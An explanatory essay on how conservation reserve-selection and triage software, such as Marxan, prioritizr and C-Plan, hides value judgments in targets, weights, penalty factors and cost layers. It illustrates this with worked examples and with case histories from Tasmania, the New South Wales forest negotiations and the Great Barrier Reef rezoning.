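# Value judgments hidden inside optimization tools for allocating scarce protective resources

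## What do these tools do, and where can a value judgment enter?

Conservation prioritization means deciding which protective actions get limited money, land or staff first. Government agencies, charities and international bodies do this when they site new national parks, plan reforestation or choose which threatened species to help, and many now use software for part of the work. A planner supplies maps of species and habitats, estimated protection costs and a goal. The program returns a map of recommended places or a ranked list.

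These programs exist because budgets fall far short of what species and habitats need. *Spatial prioritizations*, a tutorial for the free program prioritizr, works through an example that divides an Australian region into 1,130 parcels with 33 classes of vegetation. The goal is to protect 30% of each class, which would cost about 1.3 billion Australian dollars on top of the parks that already exist. With a budget of 100 million, only 15 of the 33 classes reach 30%. Which 18 fall short depends partly on choices that people made before running the program. Some of those choices are value judgments about what matters and how much, which data alone cannot settle.

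Two kinds of tool help allocate scarce protective resources. Reserve selection chooses a set of places to protect, usually with software, most commonly Marxan, Zonation or prioritizr. Triage ranks species for rescue by expected gain per unit of cost, so some species may get nothing. In both cases the money goes to actions rather than to the places or species themselves, as Game, Kareiva and Possingham (2013) stress in *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting*. A list of priority species that names no actions, such as captive breeding, therefore lacks the cost and expected benefit that a ranking needs.

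### The basic terms

A shopping trip has the same structure as a reserve plan but is small enough to work out by hand. A household needs vegetables, fruit, cheese and bread. The greengrocer sells vegetables and fruit and takes 15 minutes to visit. The cheese shop and the bakery take 10 minutes each. A farm shop outside town sells vegetables, fruit and cheese and takes 30 minutes.

| Term | Meaning in conservation | On the shopping trip |
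|---|---|---|
| Planning unit | One parcel of land or sea that the program can select or leave out | A shop |
| Feature | A species, habitat or other thing that the plan should protect | An item on the list |
| Target | The amount of a feature that the plan must protect, such as 30% of its range | One loaf, one piece of cheese |
| Cost layer | A map giving each planning unit the cost that the program tries to keep low | The minutes each shop takes |
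| Weight | A number that makes one feature, person or outcome count for more than another | How much worse it is to lack cheese than to lack bread |
| Objective function | The formula whose value the program makes as small or as large as it can | Total minutes, plus a charge for anything missing |
| Complementarity | The extent to which a place adds features that the places already chosen lack | What a shop sells that the earlier shops did not |

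The greengrocer, the cheese shop and the bakery together supply the whole list in 35 minutes, while the farm shop and the bakery take 40. The farm shop looks best on its own because it stocks three of the four items, but once the greengrocer is on the route it adds only cheese, which the cheese shop supplies in a third of the time. In these programs, a place's worth likewise depends on what else is in the plan. This is called complementarity, and Kukkala and Moilanen (2012), in *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*, note that writers in the field often cite it as the field's defining concept.

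Changing the settings changes the best plan, even though the shops, their stock and their distances stay the same. If the household minimizes stops instead of minutes, the best plan is the farm shop and the bakery, which takes two stops instead of three. If it still minimizes minutes but can skip items, with a penalty of 8 minutes for each, the best plan is to visit only the greengrocer. That trip takes 15 minutes and skips two items, for a total of 31, compared with 35 for buying everything. If the penalty for skipping cheese alone rises to 12, the best plan includes the cheese shop but still leaves out the bakery, for a total of 33.

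The tutorial shows the same effect on a larger scale. When its planner adds weights that favour the rarer vegetation classes, 15 classes still reach 30% on the same budget, but Banksia woodlands have replaced another class among them.

### Facts and value judgments

A factual claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false, even if nobody has the evidence yet. Planners often face questions of fact and value together, as they do with habitat fragmentation. Most planners would rather have a few large reserves than many scattered pieces, and the software lets them add a penalty for scattered plans, but they have to decide how large the penalty should be.

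Part of the answer depends on a factual question, whether breaking a habitat into pieces reduces the number of species that survive in it. Ecologists have argued over this for years, and Martin, Galán-Acedo and colleagues (2026), in *Habitat fragmentation can either increase or decrease with habitat loss*, trace much of the dispute to study design. Some researchers compare an unbroken landscape with a broken one that also contains less habitat, and they usually find fewer species in the second. Others keep the total amount of habitat the same and vary only the number of pieces, and they typically find no loss of species and sometimes a gain.

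Defenders of the combined comparison reply that in practice clearing land almost always fragments it, so there is little point in separating the two. Martin and her co-authors tested that reply on 150,000 randomly chosen forest locations. Where forest shrank between 2000 and 2020, it became more fragmented in 51% of cases and less fragmented in 44%. That weakens the reply considerably, but the wider dispute continues. *Species turnover does not rescue biodiversity in fragmented landscapes* (Gonçalves-Souza et al., 2025) reported lower diversity in fragmented landscapes, based on 4,006 taxa in 37 studies. Lenore Fahrig, one of Martin's co-authors, has since worked with other colleagues on the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

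Better evidence could settle how fragmentation affects species, though the question is difficult. Evidence alone would not settle how large the penalty for fragmentation should be. Even if ecologists agreed that splitting a forest in four eliminates 5% of its species, an agency would still have to decide whether to avoid that loss if doing so meant giving up a wetland elsewhere. Game and colleagues consider a strong preference for unfragmented habitat legitimate, provided that planners keep it separate from the scientific assessment of what fragmentation does.

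The software makes that hard because it uses a single number for both. The prioritizr tutorial says the right penalty depends on the size of the parcels, the costs and the effect of fragmentation on survival, which all sound like matters of fact. The *Marxan User Manual* (Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues, 2020) calls the level of compactness subjective and puts the word "correct" in quotation marks when discussing it.

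Decisions about extinction risk also combine a factual estimate with a value judgment. A biologist can estimate the probability that a population of a given size will survive for a given number of years. No action can raise that probability to 1, so, as Wilhere (2008) argues, how much habitat is enough depends on how much risk society will accept. Wilhere calls the choice of a target probability, whether 0.99, 0.95 or 0.50, an ethical judgment and would leave it to a political process.

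### A scoring scale and a look-up table

Judgments of this kind can disappear into very simple arithmetic. Game and colleagues take an example from The Nature Conservancy, the large American conservation charity where Game and Kareiva worked. Its planners rated each habitat on size, condition and surroundings, turned the ratings into points and averaged them. "Very good" earned 4 points, "good" 3.5, "fair" 2.5 and "poor" 1. The ranking of two habitats then depends on what "good" is worth (the totals below give the same order as the averages):

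| Habitat | Ratings | Total if "good" is 3.5 | Total if "good" is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fair, fair, fair | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| B | good, good, poor | 8 | 7 |

Habitat B wins on the original scale and loses on the altered one, with a tie at 3.25. Neither habitat changes, and both scales preserve the order of the ratings, which is all that the words "good", "fair" and "poor" convey. But adding the points requires assuming that the gaps between them mean something, for instance that "very good" is exactly four times as good as "poor", or that two steps up from "fair" to "good" outweigh one step down from "fair" to "poor".

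Game and colleagues treat this as a case of arbitrariness and recommend measuring on natural scales wherever possible, such as hectares instead of points for size. This is sound advice, but measuring size in hectares doesn't determine how much extra size makes up for poor condition. Whoever picks the points decides this, probably without noticing.

Some planners see that simple adding is too crude and write out a rule for every combination instead. Game and colleagues reproduce such a look-up table from a real planning process in which two of them later took part. It combines the size of a habitat patch with its context, meaning its surroundings, to give an overall rank:

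| Context | Size: very good | Size: good | Size: fair | Size: poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | Very good | Very good | Good | Good |
| Good | Very good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |

The table rates a patch with fair size and fair context as poor. Perhaps its creators believed that two middling scores make each other worse. Or perhaps they thought a manager could repair one weakness but not both, which is a judgment about feasibility, not about the patch's worth. The table also rates a small patch in very good surroundings as good, but a patch of very good size in poor surroundings as only fair. That could mean that context matters more than size, or that context is harder to fix, but neither reading explains why the difference appears only in this pair of cells.

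Another oddity is that the grid's columns for fair and poor size are identical, so a project that enlarged a patch from poor to fair would never improve its rank, whatever the surroundings. This might be a considered view about minimum useful size, or it might equally be an accident of filling in sixteen cells. Readers can't recover the reasons from the table, so they can't dispute them, which is the main complaint of Game and colleagues. They would prefer an open admission that priorities rest on intuition to a table that hides it under a "numerical veneer". In a later exercise, Game had staff sketch their preferences as curves so that colleagues could see and dispute them.

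### Five ways a judgment gets hidden

The scoring scale and the look-up table are both visible on the page, even if the reasons for them are not. Larger programs offer more places for a judgment to go unnoticed:

1. A number given without reasons. The prioritizr tutorial counts the rarest vegetation class ten times as heavily as the most widespread one, and explains why rare classes should count for more but not why ten times.
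2. A default setting, which is a value that the software uses unless the user changes it. In a demonstration by Serra-Sogas and colleagues, Marxan's default penalty of 1 for missing a target produced plans that left out one of three species, while a penalty of 10 saved all three.
3. A cost or data map taken over from elsewhere. *Potential Distribution Modeling and Conservation Gap Identification* (2025), a study of ten rare plants in the Chinese province of Hubei, builds its cost layer out of GDP and land-use data.
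4. The shape of a formula. In the standard target formula, as Carwardine, Klein and colleagues (2008) explain in *Hitting the target and missing the point*, protecting more of a feature adds nothing once the plan has reached the target.
5. The omission of something nobody entered. Marxan treats a species as absent from any parcel without a record of it, including parcels that nobody ever surveyed.

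A conservation target may have a good reason behind it even if it has no ecological basis. International bodies have recommended protecting 10% to 30% of each major vegetation type. Carwardine and colleagues say these figures lack scientific validity, but they also explain that a uniform percentage treats habitats fairly and stops governments from skipping the ones that farmers or loggers want. That is a respectable value judgment, and anyone who knows the reason can dispute it, but the reason tends to get lost when later planners copy the percentage. According to *Systematic conservation planning for nature recovery* (2025), planners rarely have the population data they would need and often fall back on rules of thumb or policy goals.

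A planner who sets no weights still makes a value judgment. *Multi-Objective Spatial Prioritisation for Protected-Area Network Expansion in Xinjiang, China* (2026) uses no explicit weights and states that the size of each target expresses the importance of the feature instead. A species with a 60% target therefore gets higher priority than one with a 20% target.

The choice of map can matter as much as any number. *Different Data for Different Goals* (2025), a study of sagebrush country, ran the same kind of selection with different ecological layers and got different sites. Using a layer for low resilience led to sites with more pygmy rabbits and sagebrush sparrows, but fewer Brewer's sparrows and worse prospects for the greater sage-grouse. Choosing that layer for its information about resilience would also have favoured pygmy rabbits over sage-grouse.

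A reviewer who suspects a number or a map can rerun the tool with a different one and see how much the answer changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. This works much less well on omissions, because there is no entry to vary. Serra-Sogas and colleagues say the assumption Marxan users violate most often is that their data are even and unbiased. Biologists record more species near roads, towns and research stations, so the program steers reserves towards places that people have already studied. Users can partly correct for this by modelling where species probably live, but this does not work for a sacred site that nobody thought to list as a feature.

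Users can see more of these choices in some tools than in others. UN Biodiversity Lab's *Summary of Tools for Participatory Spatial Planning* compares three free tools for governments. WePlan-Forests, which plans the restoration of tropical forests, comes with global data and a built-in formula, and users can adjust only the targets. The Marxan Planning Platform lets users set nearly everything, but they need some skill with mapping software and must supply most of the data themselves. For a ministry with no mapping staff, the only practical option may be the ready-made tool, whose builders have already made most of the value judgments.

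## How did choosing nature reserves become a job for software?

For most of the twentieth century, governments created nature reserves one at a time, often when a campaign succeeded or when nobody else wanted the land. Bob Pressey, who ran the conservation planning unit of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, described the result in his editorial for *Reserve Design and Selection*, a 1999 special issue of the journal PARKS. He wrote that reserves around the world cluster in landscapes that have the least value for uses such as logging and mining, and that least need protection. He called such decisions ad hoc. Some people protected favourite places without looking at the rest of the region, and some governments wanted more protected hectares and cared little which ones.

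In Tasmania, for example, secure national parks and similar reserves covered 22% of the island by the end of the 1980s. Yet *Reservation Status and Priorities for Tasmanian Plants* (Kirkpatrick, Gilfedder and colleagues, 1991) found that almost a fifth of the native species in the larger of the two main groups of flowering plants lacked adequate protection. It counted 168 species with no known population in a secure reserve, plus 19 that grow only in Tasmania and had too little protection. Most of the gaps were in the Midlands, the dry, grassy country between Launceston and Hobart, where clearing was still shrinking the remaining native vegetation. Because the parks had been put elsewhere, grassland plants got less protection without anyone having to argue that they mattered less.

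From the 1970s, some planners gave each site points for qualities such as size or rarity and added them up. This forced them to compare sites, but it ignored complementarity, or what each site would add to those already chosen. A planner could therefore pay twice to protect the same rare frogs in two neighbouring wetlands. The remedy was to rescore the remaining sites after each choice.

### Kirkpatrick's method

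Jamie Kirkpatrick of the University of Tasmania published a method for doing this in 1983. It needs no elaborate software, and for a small region a patient person could follow it with pencil and paper:

1. Divide the region into sites and list the species in each that still lack protection.
2. Give every species a score and add up the scores for each site.
3. Choose the site with the highest total.
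4. Cross off the species that now have enough protection.
5. Score the remaining sites again and repeat until the list is empty.

In their 1991 study, Kirkpatrick and his co-authors applied the method to the unprotected plants, using map squares of 10 by 10 kilometres, and published the weights they used. An endangered species scored 3, a vulnerable species 2 and any other species 1. A species that grows only in Tasmania needed two reserves instead of one. Until it had its first, it scored 6 if endangered and 4 if vulnerable.

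An invented example with four squares shows how the scores work. Species E is endangered but also grows outside Tasmania, V is vulnerable and grows only in Tasmania, and a to f are ordinary species.

| Square | Species | First score | After choosing square 1 | After choosing square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, V, a | 8 | chosen | chosen |
| 2 | E, a, b, c | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | V, b | 5 | 3 | 3 |
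| 4 | c, d, e, f | 4 | 4 | chosen |

The method picks squares 1, 4 and 3, in that order, which gives every species the protection it needs. A planner who picked the three squares with the highest initial scores would choose 1, 2 and 3 and leave species d, e and f unprotected. The ranking also depends on the weights. If every species scored 1 and needed only one reserve, square 1 would fall from first place to third, behind squares 2 and 4.

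The same thing happened with the actual Tasmanian priority list. The third-ranked area, Middlesex Plains and the Vale of Belvoir, would bring five new species into reserves, three of them endangered and one vulnerable. The fourth, Cape Portland and Petal Point, would bring in eleven, only one of them threatened. By number of new species alone, Cape Portland would have ranked higher.

Anyone who disagreed with that order could find its cause in two sentences of the methods section. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also explained that they required less protection for species that grow elsewhere because other places would protect them too. They admitted that their standard was less than minimal for preserving genetic variety within a species, and said they chose it to make the biggest gaps easy to see. They did not explain why an endangered plant should count for three ordinary ones rather than two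 or five. The method also left out cost, so a square of valuable farmland was as easy to choose as a square of scrub. Still, it relied on few judgments, and a reader could quickly list nearly all of them.

### More rules, more choices

Other researchers soon developed similar methods, and Justus and Wakil (2021) count these algorithms among the advances that made conservation biology a rigorous science in the 1980s. The methods differed in how they picked the next site. Kirkpatrick's favours richness, because it picks the site that adds the most species, or the most points. Others favour rarity, starting with sites that contain something found nowhere else and then looking for the rarest feature still missing.

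Both approaches are meant to continue until they have met every target, but if the money runs out first, the order in which they choose sites matters. A richness rule will tend to have protected many species by then, while a rarity rule will tend to have protected the species with the fewest other chances of protection.

Such rules must also break ties, for example when ten sites contain the rarest missing feature. The program can choose at random, take the first site on the list or apply a further test, such as preferring the smallest site. Pressey, Possingham and Day (1997), in *Effectiveness of Alternative Heuristic Algorithms for Identifying Indicative Minimum Requirements*, compared 30 sets of rules on the dry grazing country of western New South Wales. They divided it into 1,885 sites, each about the size of a grazing property, with 248 types of land to protect, and ran every set 100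 times because some choices were random.

For the simpler goal of including each type of land at least once, even the good rules needed 5% to 10% more land or sites than the smallest possible plan. Different rules also did best when the researchers used only part of the data. Pressey and colleagues therefore warned against assuming that the chosen sites are worth more than the rest, because the difference might come only from the rules.

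That warning matters to anyone whose land the program might select. A farmer who asks why it picked one property over the next may want an ecological reason, when in fact the two tied and the program took the first on the list. Tie-breaking looks like a technical detail, and few people would think to ask about it.

### Irreplaceability

A program that prints one plan doesn't show the other plans that would have worked. Pressey, Watts and colleagues (2009) write in *The C-Plan Conservation Planning System* that this limitation led them to a new measure, irreplaceability, in the early 1990s. It is the likelihood that a plan will need a particular place to meet all its targets. A place with a value of 100% is in every plan that works, while a place with a low value has many substitutes.

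For a small region, planners can work out a place's irreplaceability by listing every plan that meets the targets and calculating the percentage that include that place. Suppose a plan has room for two areas out of four and must protect 100 hectares of heath. Area A has 70 hectares, B and C have 50 each, and D has 30. Four pairs reach the target: A with B, A with C, A with D, and B with C. A appears in three of the four, so its irreplaceability is 75%. B and C each score 50%, and D scores 25%.

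If the target rises to 120 hectares, only two pairs still meet it, A with B and A with C. A becomes totally irreplaceable and D's irreplaceability drops to zero, although the heath itself has not changed. Pressey wrote in his article for PARKS that irreplaceability always depends on the target. But people looking at a coloured map can easily mistake it for a fact about the place, like altitude, and forget that somebody chose the target.

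Real regions have too many possible combinations of areas to list. Part of north-eastern New South Wales had about 1,800 areas and 430 natural features. Pressey's colleague Simon Ferrier instead devised a statistical estimate that took about 30 seconds to update for 15,000 areas.

Another problem arose in places full of unique species, such as the Succulent Karoo, a desert region of South Africa. Most of the areas a plan needs there can score 100%, even though one holds a single unique plant and another holds dozens. In the New South Wales forests, Pressey's team dealt with a similar problem by calculating a separate value for each feature in an area and adding up the values. This gives a more useful ranking, but it counts a common type of woodland and a nearly extinct orchid equally. Kirkpatrick had printed his view of how much different features should count, using the numbers 3, 2 and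 1. In the summed version, the judgment that all features count equally is built into the addition, and a negotiator looking at the map would have no particular reason to notice it.

### C-Plan and the New South Wales forests

By 1995 Pressey's group had a prototype that could recalculate irreplaceability on screen, and a political dispute over forests gave them a use for it. In 1992 Australia's governments had promised a system of forest reserves that would be comprehensive, adequate and representative. Simon Clark, who represented the conservation movement in the later talks, describes the dispute that followed this promise in *Analysis of the Regional Forest Agreement Policy and Comprehensive Regional Assessment Process*. In January 1995 the timber industry blockaded the federal parliament with log trucks, and a month later 50,000 people around the country marched against woodchipping.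 That March the Labor Party won the New South Wales election by one seat, after its leader, Bob Carr, promised to save the forests.

Carr's government decided to base its talks on the prototype, which Pressey's team rebuilt as C-Plan. In April and May 1996, two teams of negotiators spent four weeks negotiating over 2.4 million hectares of public forest, with each team covering different regions. C-Plan's map coloured blocks of forest, averaging 250 hectares, from red for the highest irreplaceability to pale blue for the lowest. Whenever the negotiators agreed to protect a block, C-Plan counted its contents towards the targets and recoloured the remaining blocks. Blocks whose species now had enough protection elsewhere turned paler, which showed the timber side where logging would interfere less with the targets.

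C-Plan also asked its users to give a reason for each decision and stored the answers. Pressey intended this as a deterrent, expecting that people would find it harder to trade away a forest for political convenience if they had to write down why.

The talks led to nine new national parks and nature reserves, a temporary halt to logging on about 816,000 hectares, and agreements on hardwood supply for five years. Pressey called C-Plan highly successful and noted that every party stayed to the end, including some that had been very hostile. Outside the talks, however, an alliance of environment groups found the government's report on the options inadequate, as Macdonald (1996) reported in *Battle for NSW forests continues*. That July, the alliance published its own reserve plan, which covered around 1.2 million hectares.

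The talks of 1996 were meant as a first stage. A second round, between 1996 and 2000, produced the permanent boundaries, but it went worse. Clark describes how fewer and fewer groups were allowed to take part. At the talks over the Eden region in November 1997, smaller interest groups still took part, though with less authority than the main parties. In October 1998 the organizers of the north-east talks shut out the smaller groups and the Indigenous representatives. A year later, in the southern region, they excluded everyone outside government.

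The government had promised at Eden to carry out whatever the parties agreed on, but they agreed on nothing, so it drew the reserves itself. According to Clark, the timber industry offered its support in a marginal seat in exchange for a smaller reserve system in the north-east. Carr called his decision to protect 375,000 hectares there a great one for the forests, but Pugh (1998) reported in *Carr's north-east forest sell-out* that conservation groups called it a betrayal of his promises.

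Pressey and Clark disagree more about the outcome than about the software. Pressey blames politics, a lack of cooperation and unresolved arguments over targets for the process's problems, but says C-Plan still helped to locate and design extensive new reserves. Clark calls the process a failure, although he grants that the 780,000 hectares it protected were biologically rich, unlike most earlier reserves. He found C-Plan highly functional, but thinks it probably drew attention away from what settling a dispute requires, such as meeting each side's legitimate needs and agreeing on what the talks are about.

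The argument over targets matters most here because every colour on the map depended on them. A committee of federal and state officials had set the national criteria, and the final 1997 version gave specific targets for forest types, old-growth forest and wilderness but only general aims for species. It also said that planners should meet the targets "where practicable". That phrase allowed smaller reserves for economic reasons, and no number on the map represented it.

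Conservation representatives asked the assessors to consider how climate change would affect wildlife, but the assessors left it out of the analysis because they thought it was too hard to handle at a regional scale. C-Plan stored the negotiators' reasons for picking one block over another, but Clark found that the governments published no justification for the final boundaries in any of the regions.

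### Pressey's case and the sceptics

In his 1999 editorial, written between the second and the last of these rounds, Pressey described systematic planning as "explicit, transparent, repeatable". He meant that planners can explain a result by pointing to the data, goals and selection rules, and that anyone who runs the program with the same inputs will get the same answer. He claimed somewhat less for results that experts adjust by hand, saying that written reasons make their choices transparent, though perhaps not fully repeatable.

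He had been hearing objections for almost twenty years. Some critics said the work was a waste of time because governments do not base important decisions on data and explicit goals. Others thought the methods were too simple for the real world, or wanted his research money spent on wildlife surveys and land purchases. At a conference in 1991, someone told one of his colleagues in front of a large audience that he should work for an imaginary National Ecological Research Organisation, or NERO, because he was fiddling while Rome burned.

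Pressey replied that the critics had been proved wrong, citing the forests and three other projects, in Guyana, South Africa and the north-western United States. But he conceded that there are "no known algorithms for eliminating political pragmatism", and he did not claim that software necessarily beats a group of experts with maps and pens. He thought its advantage was that it could alert those experts to places they had overlooked and handle more data than they could.

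The forest talks partly support both sides. The first objection fits the north-east decision well, if Clark's account of the electoral deal is right. But the claim that data never matter is hard to reconcile with 780,000 hectares of reserves in rich forest, after a century in which reserves had mostly gone to land with little commercial value. Pressey should have used the word "repeatable" more carefully. The program will produce the same map from the same targets, apart from some random choices, but two people may choose different targets and get different maps, and the program cannot determine which targets are better.

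Explicitness is also a matter of degree. The Tasmanian study had a handful of numbers, but a plan for 430 features needs 430 targets. All of them are on file, but hardly anyone will read them. A person who objects to one has to find it and show that changing it would alter the result. Officials with the software can do that in an afternoon, while a sawmill worker or a small conservation group may not be able to.

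### The Great Barrier Reef

The largest test of these methods was in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, which covers about 344,000 square kilometres of sea off north-eastern Australia. In the late 1990s, no-take zones, where nobody may fish or collect anything, made up less than 5% of the park. Most of that area was coral reef, and much of it lay in the remote far north, so protection had gone largely to places that few people wanted to use, as it had on land. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, the federal agency in charge, set out to protect examples of every habitat.

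Scientists first divided the park into 70 bioregions, 30 of reef and 40 of other seabed, each with similar wildlife and physical conditions throughout. An independent scientific committee then wrote eleven biophysical principles. One called for no-take zones in at least 20% of every bioregion. Others asked for zones at least 20 kilometres across wherever possible, several zones per bioregion in case a disaster struck one, and whole reefs instead of parts. A second committee added four social, economic and management principles, which included placing the zones where they would disturb existing uses least and where the public could understand and accept them.

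The committees did much of the weighing before anyone ran a program. The scientists presented the 20% as a minimum, not an ideal. The figure rested on expert opinion about how much protection would be enough, and so partly on a judgment about acceptable risk. But the Authority published the principles, so fishers who thought the figure too high and conservationists who thought it too low could read it and object.

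The Authority used Marxan, a program that grew out of Ian Ball's doctoral thesis. Marxan could handle the percentages. It worked less well for principles such as keeping zones connected by currents and larvae, for which nobody had good enough maps, so planners applied those using their own judgment. They treated Marxan's plans as a starting point and moved the boundaries themselves.

The public prompted many of the boundary changes. The Authority received about 10,000 submissions in 2002, before it had drawn a map, and more than 21,000 on the draft plan in 2003. People marked the places where they fished, anchored or took tourists, and planners shifted zones where they could do so and still meet the principles. Planners also straightened many edges and tied them to landmarks or simple coordinates, so that people in small boats could tell which side of the line they were on. People made these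 changes, not an optimizer, and a plan that Marxan scored as slightly worse could easily be better for a fisher without a satellite receiver.

The new zoning took effect on 1 July 2004. No-take zones covered about 33% of the park and at least 20% of every bioregion. Compared with the forest talks, the public saw more of the reasoning and had two chances to change the result, and the agency had the legal power to complete the rezoning. The published principles made the main ecological judgments easier to see than they had been in New South Wales. The judgments about people were harder to trace, because the principle of disturbing existing uses as little as possible includes no rule for how many lost fishing days outweigh a better piece of reef, and the final map alone does not show which boundaries came from the software, a submission or a planner's sense of what would be fair.

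The federal government also handled payments for lost fishing grounds outside the software, through an aid package for fishing businesses and the companies that depended on them. The package eventually cost more than 200 million Australian dollars, many times the first estimates. No version of the zoning plan had included this money in the cost that Marxan was designed to keep low.

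## What does a reserve-selection program actually optimize?

Marxan gives each possible plan a score and searches for the plan with the lowest one. The formula for the score is its objective function. Anything outside the formula, such as the aid package for fishing businesses on the Great Barrier Reef, has no influence on which plan wins. Ball, in *Mathematical Applications for Conservation Ecology*, the doctoral thesis of 2000 that led to Marxan, gave the formula in almost the form that planners use today:

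*score = total cost + b × boundary length + sum over all features of (F × R × share of target missed)*

### Cost, boundary and penalty

Each planning unit has a single cost, and the program adds up the costs of the units in the plan. The cost can be a purchase price, lost income or area. If the planner enters 1 for every unit, the program keeps the number of units low. A planner who wants to count two kinds of cost must first combine them into one number, and Serra-Sogas and colleagues warn in the Marxan manual that combining money with a social cost requires arbitrary weights.

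The boundary length is the length of the plan's edge, where selected units meet unselected ones. A single block has less edge than scattered pieces, so a higher multiplier b favours compact plans. The multiplier also converts distance into cost. If costs are in millions of dollars and b is 2, the planner is willing to pay up to $2 million to remove one kilometre of edge. Planners can also enter an invented length for some edges, for example to steer reserves away from towns. Serra-Sogas and colleagues point out that this biases the selection and that everyone with a stake in the plan has a right to know why.

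The rest of the score is a penalty for every feature that falls short of its target. Each penalty is F × R × the share of the target missed, which runs from 0 when the plan meets the target to 1 when it holds none of the feature. R is the program's estimate of the cost of meeting that target if no other feature mattered. F, the feature penalty factor, is a number the planner sets for each feature, and Ball described it as mainly a measure of the feature's relative worth. A plan that meets half of a species' target therefore has F × R × 0.5 added to its score.

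To estimate R, the program takes the planning unit that supplies the most of the feature for its cost, then the next best, until it reaches the target. In Ball's example, the target is 10, and four units cost 2, 4, 5 and 8 and hold 3, 5, 5 and 6 of the feature. The program takes the first three at a total cost of 11, although the second and third alone would meet the target for 9. Ball didn't mind an overestimate, because the danger is a penalty too low to make protection worthwhile.

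Yet even 11 is too low here if F is 1. Leaving boundaries aside, a plan with only the units that cost 2 and 4 holds 8 of the required 10 and scores 6 + 11 × 0.2 = 8.2. The cheapest plan that meets the target scores 9, which is worse because lower scores are better. F has to exceed about 1.4 for the plan that meets the target to score better.

R also adds a judgment that few planners would state openly. Because R is a price, the program sets a higher penalty for missing a species on expensive land than for missing one on cheap land, even when the planner gives both species the same factor.

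### Frogs and orchids

A region with four sites is small enough to solve by hand. This one has 100 frogs and 100 orchids, and two possible cost layers:

| Site | Frogs | Orchids | Price of land | Access that residents would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If a planner sets a target of 30% of each species and counts the price of land, the program picks site C, which costs 7. Sites A and B together would also meet the target, but they cost 9. If the target rises to 50%, C no longer meets it and the program picks A and B.

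Now suppose the planner goes back to 30% but counts lost access instead of the price of land. Residents use C heavily and A and B hardly at all, so the loss is 4 for A and B and 9 for C, and the program picks A and B. The planner who wanted to protect more nature and the planner who wanted to spare the residents get the same map, so the map alone doesn't show which goal produced it.

Compactness can reverse the choice again. Suppose each site is a separate square with 4 kilometres of edge, and b is the penalty per kilometre. Using the access costs, A and B together score 4 + 8b and C scores 9 + 4b, so C has the lower score once b exceeds 1.25. A planner who sets b at 2 would therefore choose C, which takes 5 more units of access from residents and saves 4 kilometres of edge.

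So far the program has had to meet the targets. In Marxan it can miss them and pay the penalty instead. Take the land prices and the 50% target again, and ignore boundaries. The cheapest way to protect 50 frogs is site A, so R is 5 for the frog. For the orchid it is site B, so R is 4. The scores depend on the factors as follows:

| Plan | Both factors 1 | Both factors 2 | Frog 2, orchid 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
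| Protect nothing | 9 | 18 | 12 |
| A | 9 | 13 | **7** |
| B | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| A and B | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| C | 10.6 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

All other plans score worse than A and B in every column. With both factors at 2, the program picks A and B and meets both targets. If the planner lowers the orchid's factor to 0.5, the penalty for leaving the orchid out is only 0.5 × 4 = 2, while site B costs 4. The program then picks A alone and leaves the orchid out. Ball had described how, when a factor is below 1, the program may not pick a site that contributes no other feature.

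With a factor of 1, plans that protect both species, either one or neither all score 9, so chance determines which of these plans a run returns. Serra-Sogas and colleagues treat 1 as the default in the demonstration where Marxan left out one of three species. Elsewhere in the manual, they say that a blank entry in the species file means 0, and at 0 a species has no effect on a plan's score.

Marxan does list the targets that a plan misses, so a careful user would notice that the orchid had gone. But Ball also let users relax the reporting by setting a cut-off, such as 98% of the target, above which the program reports the target as met. Ball reasoned that small misses may not matter if planners chose the targets "somewhat arbitrarily". Serra-Sogas and colleagues advise anyone who wants a cut-off below 95% to consider changing the targets instead.

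### How Marxan searches

Four sites allow only 16 plans, but 100 planning units allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far too many to check, so Marxan uses a search method called simulated annealing. It starts from a random set of units. At each step, it picks one unit at random and calculates how the score would change if that unit were added to the plan, or removed if already in it. If the score would fall, the program makes the change.

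If the score would rise, the program sometimes makes the change anyway, with a probability of e^(−rise ÷ temperature). The temperature starts high and falls during the run, so the program accepts many such changes early on and almost none at the end. This lets it leave a mediocre plan that no single change would improve. By default, a run takes a million steps.

Because of the randomness, two runs can produce different plans. The default is 10 runs, but Serra-Sogas and colleagues recommend 100. A unit's selection frequency is the share of runs that include it. Serra-Sogas and colleagues say that users display selection frequency more often than any other output. On a coloured map, it looks much like C-Plan's irreplaceability.

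However, a place can have a selection frequency of 100% without being irreplaceable. The frequency means only that the place helps to keep the score low, which may be due more to its price or position than to its wildlife. If the target is 30% and costs are land prices, site C would appear in nearly every run, but A and B also meet the targets, and for 2 units more they protect half of each species.

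Serra-Sogas and colleagues also caution against the label "best", which Marxan gives to the lowest-scoring run. Version 2.43 gave it to the last run instead.

### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

The prioritizr package can solve a stricter problem, called the minimum set problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the plan includes unit i and 0 otherwise, cᵢ the cost of unit i, rᵢⱼ the amount of feature j in unit i, and Tⱼ the target for feature j. The program minimizes the sum of cᵢxᵢ while keeping the sum of rᵢⱼxᵢ at or above Tⱼ for every feature.

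prioritizr's *add min set objective* explains that this is the same as a Marxan problem with b set to 0, except that the plan always meets the targets and needs no penalty factors. A planner therefore cannot lose the orchid by setting a factor too low, the way one did above.

prioritizr also searches differently. Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues, in *Advances in systematic conservation planning to meet global biodiversity goals*, count exact methods like prioritizr's among the field's main recent advances, because they are mathematically guaranteed to find the best plan and usually run faster on problems of this kind. In practice users often accept slightly less. The default in the tutorial lets the program stop once it has a plan within 10% of the best possible score.

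The minimum set spreads losses across features only by requiring each one to meet its target. It doesn't penalize losses that leave a feature at or above its target. With a 30% target, the program leaves 70 frogs and 70 orchids outside the reserve, and a plan that leaves out only 50 of each doesn't score better for protecting more.

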